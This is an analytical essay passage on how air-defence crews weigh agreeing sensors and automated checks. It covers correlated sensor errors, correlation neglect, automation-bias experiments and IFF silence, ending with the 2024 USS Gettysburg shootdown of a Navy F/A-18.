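Researchers have long modelled the operator as a detector of this kind. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the person and the automatic monitor as watching partly correlated noisy channels. Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues (2025), in *Normative or Confirmative*, set out the limits on what such a pair can achieve. They measure sensitivity as *d′*, the gap between the average scores of threats and harmless objects in standard deviations. In the first section's invented example, where harmless objects averaged 0 and threats 2, *d′* was 2.

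Two detectors with independent errors can together reach a *d′* of at most √(*d′*₁² + *d′*₂²). If each has a *d′* of 2, the pair could reach 2.83. With the threshold halfway between the averages, hits would rise from 84% to 92% and false alarms would fall from 16% to 8%. If both detectors observe the same source, the pair can do no better than its better member.

### How two sensors come to make the same mistake

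A common-cause error is a single fault or condition that misleads several sensors or checks at once. It can enter an air-defence system in several ways.

The most obvious way to check one sensor against another is to use two radars of the same type, as the two batteries did before the F/A-18 shootdown. The second radar protects against faults in one set, such as a failing component, and its different viewing angle may help. But it protects poorly against a design mistake, because both radars measure the same properties of an object and apply the same criteria to them. If an aircraft's descent resembles an anti-radiation missile's to one Patriot battery, it may well do so to the next.

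One sensor often cues another by telling it where to look, because searching a small area is quicker than scanning the whole sky. But if the second radar accepts fainter echoes in that area, it becomes more likely to find something there whether or not a missile is present. When a real aircraft has caused the false warning, the second radar will also find the aircraft. This confirms only that an object exists, but a crew can easily take it as confirmation that the object is hostile.

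Different sensors can also feed the same software. If one program combines a radar track with data from an aircraft and then assigns the identity, a mistake in the program affects the result even if the inputs were good. The program can also attach a report about one object to another object's track, making the combined warning wrong even though both sensors were right.

Finally, sensors can share an environment. Radio interference can disturb every radar in an area at once, and if Postol's conjecture about ghost tracks is right, a second radar can even help cause the error.

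Sometimes no sensor is at fault, but the network delivers one report twice. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) describes how the United States guards against this in its missile-warning system. Under the instruction, which US Strategic Command issued in 2011 and may since have replaced, sites send each report over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. When the slow copy arrives, a computer deletes it so that the centre doesn't process the same event again. It is also an error for a site to release a single missile under two track numbers, and the site must cancel one of them at once. These rules cannot catch two separately produced reports that are wrong for the same reason.

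### Two kinds of physics

To guard against common-cause error in nuclear warning, the United States uses dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the US military must confirm an incoming ballistic missile with two different information sources before it launches a retaliatory strike.

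The system Hayes describes uses infrared satellites and ground-based radars. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and a radar detects radio waves reflected from the missile once it has risen above the horizon. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it would not return a radar echo, and a flock of birds that confused a radar would not look like a burning rocket from space. Using physically different sensors removes many of the ways both could make the same mistake, though it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

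The instruction also has a standard called stereo coverage, which requires two satellites to be able to see the same area from different angles. This makes it easier to locate and characterise a missile, but both satellites detect infrared, so stereo coverage alone is not dual phenomenology. A display reading "two sensors" could mean either stereo coverage or dual phenomenology.

Waiting for a second kind of sensor takes time, so the United States does not apply the same standard everywhere. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that commanders in a war zone have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, accepting a greater risk of false reports to get the fastest possible one. A battery commander and a president may therefore receive warnings that come from the same satellites but have been checked to very different degrees. Hayes points out that sharing satellites and ground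 stations is a weakness, because a fault in them could affect both warning systems at once.

The rule also fails where one kind of sensor has no coverage. The instruction grades each system's coverage green when it covers at least 75% of the threat area, so even a green rating can leave gaps. Russia's gaps were much larger in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket triggered its warning system. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) concluded that Russia's satellites could reliably rule out an attack by land-based American missiles, but not one by Trident missiles from submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia's ground radars also covered only some of the approaches. A country in this position operates two kinds of sensor but has only one, or none, covering the threat that worries it most.

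Even perfect agreement between sensors settles only the question they both address. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that tracking an incoming rocket does not show that a nuclear war has begun, since the missile may carry a conventional warhead. An infrared satellite and a radar can together leave almost no doubt that a missile is coming but provide very little evidence of what it carries.

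### Counting one source several times

A crew that knew which sensors shared a fault could allow for it, but experiments suggest that many people would not, even with full information. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the tendency to count dependent reports as independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, mostly with students at the University of Bonn.

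Participants guessed how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and its average with each of the other three. This group knew how the averages were made, so they could work out the other estimates exactly, and both groups had the same information. Everyone had to pass a quiz about the set-up before starting.

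In one round the true answer was 10, and the first group saw four separate estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three estimates, so their numbers were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those gives 9.88, because the 12 is counted several times. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly, in the direction of double counting, in nine of the ten rounds. Tripling the payment made people work longer on the problem but did not make them more accurate.

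Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it), and most people scored near 0 or 1. The median in the main experiment was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The online appendix gives medians of 0.39 for a version with small design changes and 0.24 for one in which participants could choose when to begin.

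The neglect disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages. It returned when participants received four messages based on the same two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. It shrank when the same people did some rounds with overlapping messages and some without, which drew their attention to the difference. So people could do the arithmetic, but many didn't notice that they needed to. A warning system that sends one track through several centres and screens is closer to the four-message version, and its operators have far less than the five minutes participants had for each guess.

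An older experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Ben Yaakov and colleagues describe, bears more directly on how convincing agreement feels. Participants predicted students' grades from a pair of aptitude tests. They were more confident when the two tests were highly correlated, although two uncorrelated tests would have allowed better predictions. Soll later noted that the result does not show whether people liked the redundancy or the consistency.

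Ben Yaakov and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In their online experiment, 481 people played a physician deciding whether patients needed treatment. Each participant saw a number for the severity of the patient's condition and could buy advice from an automated aid, which showed a red or green light. The researchers varied the aid's accuracy and how strongly the value behind its advice correlated with the participant's number. Participants performed worse when the advice was correlated, by an amount that depended on the aid's accuracy, but they also bought it less often. Many seem to have recognised that a second opinion based on the same number was worth little.

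One likely reason is that the overlap was easy to spot. When the correlation was complete, the light turned red exactly when the participant's number reached 6. Participants also learnt after each decision whether they had been right. Feedback may matter less than it seems, though, since traders in another of Enke and Zimmermann's experiments received plenty of it and learnt little. A Patriot crew isn't told what two batteries' reports have in common, and real missiles are too rare for the crew to learn which agreements to trust.

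None of these participants was a sensor operator, and neither the Bonn students guessing quantities nor the online recruits treating imaginary patients faced a missile symbol moving towards them. Ben Yaakov and colleagues also note that earlier experiments on aided decisions conflicted, with some finding worse performance with correlated information and others finding no effect. The evidence makes it plausible that a crew would overrate agreement between similar radars, but it does not show by how much.

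### Where doubt is worth most

In the worked example, how much the operator's doubt helps depends on whether the sensors share false alarms. As before, the operator rejects half of the false warnings that reach her and 5% of the real ones. When the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, she stops about 10 false warnings over the war and lets through 0.44 of a missile on average, or about 23 false warnings stopped for each missile let through. When the sensors are independent, she still lets through 0.44 of a missile but stops only 0.02 of a false warning, so she lets through more than 20 missiles for each false warning she stops.

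Doubting a warning that two sensors agree on is valuable when the sensors share a fault and dangerous when they are independent, but the screen may look identical in both cases. Sensors that share a fault can even agree more often, although their agreement is weaker evidence. A crew that had watched its two radars agree for weeks might take this as proof that both were accurate, when both could just as well have been wrong in the same way.

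The example also assumes that the operator doubts as much after two agreeing reports as she would after one. If correlation neglect affects her, she will doubt least when the reports match, even if a shared fault caused the match. Suppose that, after a match, she rejects only 10% of the false warnings and 1% of the real ones. If the sensors share half their false alarms, her judgement would raise the predictive value from 30% to only 32%, instead of 45%.

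## Do people look less carefully once a machine has checked?

At the end of the worked example, the operator rejects fewer false warnings once two sensors agree. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They usually give people an automated aid that is nearly always right, make it fail a few times, and record who notices.

### An engine fire that was not there

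Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios. The pilots normally flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Sometimes the automation failed to report a problem, or reported one that did not exist. In the best-known case, a message warned of an engine fire. The pilots could have looked for five other signs of fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), but virtually all of them shut the engine down.

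When the pilots explained this decision afterwards, some said several other indicators had confirmed the fire, but no such indications had appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, called this "phantom memory". She thinks pilots expect cockpit instruments to agree with one another, so they can see what they expect instead of what is there. She adds that experience can make this worse, because a novice who doesn't know how a fire should look on the panel can't fill in the missing signs.

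If phantom memory also occurs under a missile warning, soldiers questioned after a mistaken launch could honestly remember more agreement between their sources than there was. Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown rests partly on what operators believed, and if Riggs is right, there was no recording to check that account against.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this did not measurably change what they did. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Since the experiment did not produce that feeling, they may simply have been more careful pilots.

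The experiment shows that trained professionals will act on a false message without checking it, but not that the automation made them less careful, because every pilot received the message. They might have reacted the same way to a colleague shouting "fire", and anyone who suspects an engine fire has good reason to hurry. To measure the machine's effect, researchers need people who do the same task without it.

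### The same events, with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka described an experiment of the same design and size in her final report to NASA. The figures here come from Skitka's *Automation*.

Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight program. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. They completed eight sessions of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted.

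Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but her averages imply 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none, although the correct information was on the same screen.

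The size of the gap on missed events may depend partly on the scoring. The unaided students were nearly perfect on those six events but got only about 82% of the 88 ordinary ones right. Skitka counted any response to the six, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. The rule was the same for both groups, so the difference is still valid, but the 3% probably understates how often the students who worked alone made errors on those events.

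The aided group still did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. But the aid alone was right on 88 events, so having a person there added less than one correct response. By Skitka's averages, the students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors but responded incorrectly to about 5 of the 88 events where its instructions were correct.

Students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than the others, and they rated the work as just as difficult and tiring. This is some evidence against the view that checks strengthen doubt, which predicts that people will use the effort a machine saves them to look harder elsewhere. But the joystick task is only a modest test of that view, because better tracking would not have helped anyone catch the aid's mistakes.

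### Not looking, and looking without seeing

Someone who follows a machine's wrong instruction may not have looked at the evidence against it, may have looked without taking it in, or may have seen it and still sided with the machine. These failures need different remedies. Making the evidence easier to see might help people who don't look, but it does little for people who see it and trust the machine more.

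Skitka tried to separate failing to look from siding with the machine by giving people both the machine's report and the conflicting evidence. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to an airport. Choices scored +1 if they followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Most students followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but these leanings cancelled out in the average. A version about an overheating car, with 69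 other students, gave an average of −0.01.

People who had both sources in front of them weighed them sensibly, so Skitka concluded that the students at the flight program had failed to check the gauges. That inference is reasonable but weak, because her scenarios stated each source's reliability as a percentage and put nobody under time pressure. People who choose sensibly under those conditions might still dismiss a conflicting gauge when they are in a hurry.

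Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at while supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the cause. The readings that could confirm its diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis, so the click log showed whether someone had checked properly.

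In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked either without an aid or with one of three. One aid gave a diagnosis, another added a list of steps to take, and the third carried out the repair itself once the student approved. The aids improved performance and reduced perceived workload, but signs of complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, however much of the job the machine did. The second experiment, which followed how these habits develop, found that a failure by the aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of good service did, so trust built up over many correct diagnoses can drop quickly. Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise from incomplete checking, from discounting contrary readings, and from "looking-but-not-seeing".

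*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises research in which some people opened the readings that exposed an error, still missed it, and afterwards had no idea what those readings had been. The paper also describes this happening to professionals. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, most pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's current mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

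Failing to look seems to be the most common of the three. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same kind of life-support task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened every reading they needed to check it.

For an air-defence crew, this means that a record of someone opening the right page is poor evidence that the operator doubted the warning. The soldiers at Echo Battery never pressed the tab that would have shown their target's flight data. Even if one of them had, a glance at the speed would have helped only if he was open to the possibility that the target wasn't a missile.

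### Boards that a robot had already inspected

In the experiments described so far, people worked alongside an aid. An operator who receives a warning that has passed an automated check is in a slightly different position, because the machine finishes checking before the operator starts. Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin studied this arrangement using circuit boards.

The 42 participants were students aged 22 to 30, half of them women. Each searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked components, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board a person uncovered and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it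 had found. The experimenters told them to find anything the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks.

The robot moved a webcam over trays of boards and paused above each one as if inspecting it, but the researchers had set the marks in advance. The students had all studied human factors, and none voiced any suspicion. Each block of 80 boards had 24 defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last, for an overall detection rate of 94.8%.

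Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects and missed 15%, while students who worked after the robot found 3.30 and missed 34%. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture and sped up from about 19 seconds a board to about 11. They also gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried, how well they had done and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students in the robot group kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

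The result is fairly weak statistically. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.029, which fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible because they predicted the direction in advance and registered the study, but a repeat with 42 other students could easily find no effect. The students in the robot group also varied much more than the others, so the group's average probably combines some who stayed alert with some who missed nearly everything.

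Even so, the students and the robot together missed far fewer defects than either did alone. Over the whole experiment, students working alone missed about 19 of 96 defects, and the robot missed 5. Together they missed about 1.7, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place. They would have missed about 0.8 if the students had searched as well after the robot as they did alone, so the robot did weaken the human check.

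The experiment is only partly comparable to air defence. The students had to find defects that the machine had missed, which is like spotting a missile that the software never reported, whereas a crew facing a false warning has to reject something that the machine has marked. The robot made no false marks, so the experiment did not test whether people would have removed them. The wrong instructions in Skitka's flight program are better evidence on that question, and the results there were worse.

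Cymek's earlier experiments replaced the robot with a person. In a 2022 study with Manzey, she had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second inspectors could see that the first made almost no errors. Over time, the second inspectors checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone. In 2018 she had found similar slacking when two people monitored the same automation.

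Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, applied the idea to security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Guards who know that others are also on guard may relax, so adding guards can improve protection less than planners expect.

How much people loaf depends on their partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews earlier experiments in which people did not loaf when their partner was only moderately reliable, and worked harder when their partner was poor. So an operator might question a mediocre check more closely than an excellent one. This is sensible up to a point, but it means the human check is weakest behind the best machines, where the few remaining errors are hardest to find.

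### Why attention might fall

Alberdi (2009) argued that the word "over-reliance" covers several different mechanisms and so encourages the wrong remedies. Organisations tend to respond with more training, although training does not address every cause. At least five explanations are possible: people save effort, they share responsibility with the machine, they hold mistaken beliefs about it, their attention is divided, or errors have become too rare to keep them alert. Most of the experiments mix several of these.

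People may look less carefully because checking takes time and concentration, and they judge that the machine makes it unnecessary. Lyell and Coiera, in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), reviewed studies from aviation-style laboratories and health care, and argued that the difficulty of verifying an aid's advice helps to explain when people skip the check. This would fit the life-support simulator, where each check needed several clicks. It fits the flight program less well, since the students could have caught a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge on the same screen. In the circuit-board experiment, the students saved no visible effort, so any saving was mental and could not be recorded by the mouse.

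The experiments with two human inspectors come closest to isolating the effect of shared responsibility, because the partner was another person and special trust in machines played no part. Skitka found signs of the effect with automation too. Among her students who had an automated aid, those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. To test whether a second person would help, she then had 144 students work either alone or in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. They missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%, or 0.6 of an event. But the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, so some of them may have been too busy to check for events the pilot missed.

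The circuit-board students who followed the robot felt just as responsible as those who worked alone, which counts against this explanation. Either responsibility was not the cause, or people don't notice when they have handed some of it over.

**Misplaced belief.** The simplest version of this explanation, that people overestimate the machine, does not fit Skitka's students. They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they followed its mistakes anyway. Within the group, however, students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors. (Skitka's summary reverses this, saying that those who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her correlations are negative.) The influence could also run the other way, because a student who checked the gauges would discover more of the aid's mistakes.

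Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the way the researchers described the adviser's competence also mattered. This experiment is more than 60 times the size of the next largest one here, and its task seems closest to air defence, but its participants were members of the public answering a survey. General knowledge of AI is also different from knowing how one weapon system behaves.

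**Divided attention.** People with several tasks are likely to take attention from the one a machine is already doing. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly when people had several tasks at once. Skitka's students had a joystick to handle, and the life-support supervisors had to record carbon dioxide readings every minute. The circuit-board students lost attention even though they had only one task, which suggests that divided attention can add to the problem but isn't needed for it.

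Time pressure has a related effect. Mosier and her co-workers gave pilots diagnostic problems in which some of the information conflicted. The pilots responded to the conflict with doubt, taking longer, consulting more sources and double-checking. When the researchers pressed them for a quick answer, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made worse diagnoses.

An inspector who works after a good machine hardly ever finds anything. Research on visual search has long found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are very rare, even when they work alone. In the circuit-board experiment, a student working alone encountered defects on 84 of the 320 boards. A student working after the robot had nothing left to find on the first 240 boards, and at most five of the last 80 had an unmarked defect. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having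 a robot partner from the effect of searching for rare defects.

Another group of students could have settled this by working alone on boards with almost no defects in the first three blocks and the same five in the last. If they also found only 3.3, the rarity of defects would explain the whole loss, and it would not matter whether a robot or a careful factory had removed the other defects.

Rarity also changes whether looking is worthwhile. The expected benefit of checking a warning is roughly

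share of warnings that are false × chance that a check exposes a false one × harm avoided

and it has to exceed the cost of checking, which for a battery may be several seconds of a missile's flight. In the previous section's example, 82% of warnings from a single sensor were false. After an independent second sensor agreed, fewer than 0.5% were. The benefit of checking falls by a factor of more than 150, and an operator who then looks less often may be acting quite reasonably. But if the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 70% of the double warnings are still false, and the benefit has hardly fallen. Someone who has learnt to relax behind independent sensors has learnt a good rule that will fail badly behind dependent ones.

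In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), participants judged whether aircraft were on course to conflict, as air-traffic controllers do, with and without an aid. They were more accurate than unaided participants when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Loft and his co-workers fitted a mathematical model to the participants' choices and response times to find out how the advice affected their decisions. When the aid was less reliable, people mostly weighed its advice against their own reading of the display. When it was highly reliable, its advice prompted their response more directly.

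### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Most participants in these experiments were students doing short, unfamiliar tasks. Researchers disagree about whether trained crews behave the same way.

One reason to expect people to look less carefully is a pooled analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and co-authors, 2013). As machines took over more of a task, people performed better in routine operation and worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The losses were most likely once a machine went beyond analysing information and began to select the action. A check that reports that a second radar agrees only analyses information, so it is far less automated than Patriot's automatic mode. But the life-support experiment found complacency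 with every type of aid, which suggests that simpler aids are not safe either.

Jamieson and Skraaning disputed how far this applies to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested trained nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected drop in performance. Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect. The theory predicts a drop only when people have come to rely on the automation and it then fails, so an experiment that doesn't create both conditions can't refute it by finding no drop.

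That is a fair defence of the theory, but less of a defence of applying it everywhere. If trained operators in a full control room never rely on their automation as heavily as students rely on a program they first used an hour ago, the theory could still be right, but designers of control rooms would have less to worry about. The dispute is then about how much skilled people rely on machines in their ordinary work, which a theory of what happens after a failure cannot settle.

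Some evidence suggests that professionals still check carefully. In a study of pilots' own incident reports, Jacobson and Mosier found that pilots with equipment problems tended to work analytically, checking one indicator against another before deciding what was wrong. But these reports come from pilots who noticed that something was wrong, so they leave out pilots who missed a problem because of automation bias.

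Another experiment suggests that more automation does not always lead to less checking. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Lorenz and co-workers in which a highly automated aid carried out repairs unless the operator vetoed them. People who used it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only made recommendations. Patriot's automatic mode worked on the same principle, but the result may not be reassuring about Patriot. The aid in the experiment gave its users a fixed period in which to object, while the other groups worked under different time pressure, so the extra checking may only show that people use a pause when they have one.

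People can also trust a good machine too little. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, which reports experiments from the Technical University of Berlin, people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Skitka's students made mistakes on about five events where the aid's instructions were correct, and resisted only about two of its six wrong instructions. Evidence that people sometimes accept false advice is not enough reason to urge them to doubt more.

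But several studies have found the bias in professionals, including the pilots who shut down the healthy engine. In another study that Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. When its advice was wrong, the pilots did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists read mammograms less accurately at every level of experience. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it.

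The evidence on professionals therefore suggests that experience does not make people immune, but it does not show how large the effect is among air-defence crews. Hardly anyone has run behavioural experiments on automation bias with soldiers. Some differences between crews and students should make crews more careful, because crew members know the equipment, can talk to other units, and make decisions where a mistake may kill someone. But students in a laboratory know that someone is watching, which Cymek and colleagues think may make them loaf less than they would at work.

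Other differences should make a crew less careful. The students met a failure in every session, in one event out of eight with Skitka's aid and one defect out of nineteen with the robot. A well-screened air-defence system might produce a false warning once in months of duty, long after the operator has stopped expecting one. A ninety-minute experiment cannot reproduce that wait. The nearest thing to a field test is the Patriot units in Kuwait, but they had the opposite experience. They saw false missile tracks for weeks before the invasion, and some of their crews did hold fire.

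## What do operators conclude when a check returns nothing?

When a check gives no answer, the operator has to decide what that means. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had queried it by IFF and received no reply, probably because the aircraft's own set had failed, but a missile would not have replied either.

By design, a correct IFF reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. The cause of the silence may even lie with the crew that asked. Its interrogator, the set that sends the question, may be faulty or lack the right codes, or the software may fail to attach a received reply to the track.

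### How much silence is worth

The 2003 war involved nine missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. Suppose that 2% of friendly aircraft (an invented figure) don't reply when queried, and that missiles never do. A crew that queried everything would get no reply from 820 friendly aircraft and 9 missiles, so an object that didn't reply would have only about a 1% chance of being a missile. The lack of a reply is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02, or 50, but it only raises the odds of a missile from about 1 to 4,600 to about 1 to 91.

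A reply is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose friends reply 98% of the time and the software wrongly attaches a friend's reply to one missile track in 10,000. A reply then divides the odds that a track is a missile by 9,800 (0.98/0.0001), while silence multiplies them by about 50.

This assumes that the crew's own set works. If it is dead, friends and enemies are equally silent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and silence carries no information. If it works some of the time, silence carries some information, but less than it would with a fully working set. The table also covers a heavy attack in which half of all objects are threats.

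| Share of replies the crew's own set loses | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent object is a threat, 2003 traffic | Same chance, heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1.1% | 98% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 0.19% | 89% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.04% | 66% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.02% | 50% |

A crew has to judge a silent object by what it believes about its own set. In the heavy attack, a crew that trusts its set will conclude that a silent object is almost certainly a threat. If the set is dead, the probability is still 50%, but the crew can't tell from the silence that the set has failed.

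Querying the same aircraft again doesn't help much, because whatever stopped the first reply will probably stop the second. The crew can learn more by querying an aircraft it already knows is friendly. If that aircraft doesn't answer either, the fault is probably in the crew's own equipment. This test can still mislead if the fault comes and goes.

### The jets that stayed "unknown"

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the US aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships with drones and anti-ship missiles. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December, Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to land on the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other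 jet. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later, and most public information about the ship's equipment comes from journalists' accounts of that report.

The ship had two main ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and both had been failing. Link 16 is a radio network over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. According to Air Force Times, it had "noticeably degraded" in the weeks before, and it was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. GMT, a little over two hours before the launches. The IFF system had also been failing intermittently. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of faults: stale replies appeared on the display, replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted successor to Mode 4) did not appear, and the system failed to match replies with tracks from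 CEC, a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft.

As the jets were returning, the watch changed in the combat information center, where the crew directs combat. The new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft was also having problems. People aboard Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

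The investigators blamed, among other things, "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Getting no IFF reply from two objects approaching the carrier during a missile attack would have been alarming if IFF had worked, but because it was faulty, the crew should have expected no reply even from its own aircraft.

The belief that everyone had landed probably did as much harm. If no friendly aircraft are in the air, an approaching object is almost certainly hostile, even before anyone queries it. A working IFF set could have corrected the mistake, since one valid reply would have shown that a friendly aircraft was still flying. Because the set was faulty, the silence seemed to confirm the belief.

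It is less clear how well the crew understood the problem. TWZ reports that the operators on duty did not know IFF was down, but also that several watchstanders told investigators it failed frequently. These may have been different people. Alternatively, sailors who had seen the system fail and recover many times may have assumed it was working unless told otherwise, which would make an intermittent fault harder to guard against than a permanent one.

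The IFF fault was not limited to Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem was "across the board", and another said the service had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg and many other American warships use. A second Aegis ship might therefore have failed to recognise the same jets for the same reason. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF and radar malfunctions, or with the investigators' finding, quoted by TWZ, that the ship's deficient IFF was among the circumstances.

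### What the commander could have known

The investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse. The Washington Times reports that the crew had "multiple data points" showing that the aircraft were friendly, though it does not list them. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a broader finding that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

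One piece of contrary evidence is public. At 11:25 p.m., the minute the firing began, the carrier group's legal adviser noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, where there was supposed to be an enemy missile. A voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The tracks may have come too late to save the first jet, but investigators found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped Gettysburg from firing on the second.

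The investigators put the most blame on Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges. They wrote that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had constrained him, that he had low awareness of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, at what The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The newspaper notes that the redacted report doesn't say whether the Navy removed him for cause.

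He was not the only one blamed. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that people up and down the chain of command had missed warning signs, kept concerns to themselves and relied too much on the ship's technology. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a planned ten-day exercise together was cut to two because there was no oiler to refuel the ships. The cruiser had no part in planning that night's strikes, and many in its combat information center did not know when the aircraft were due back.

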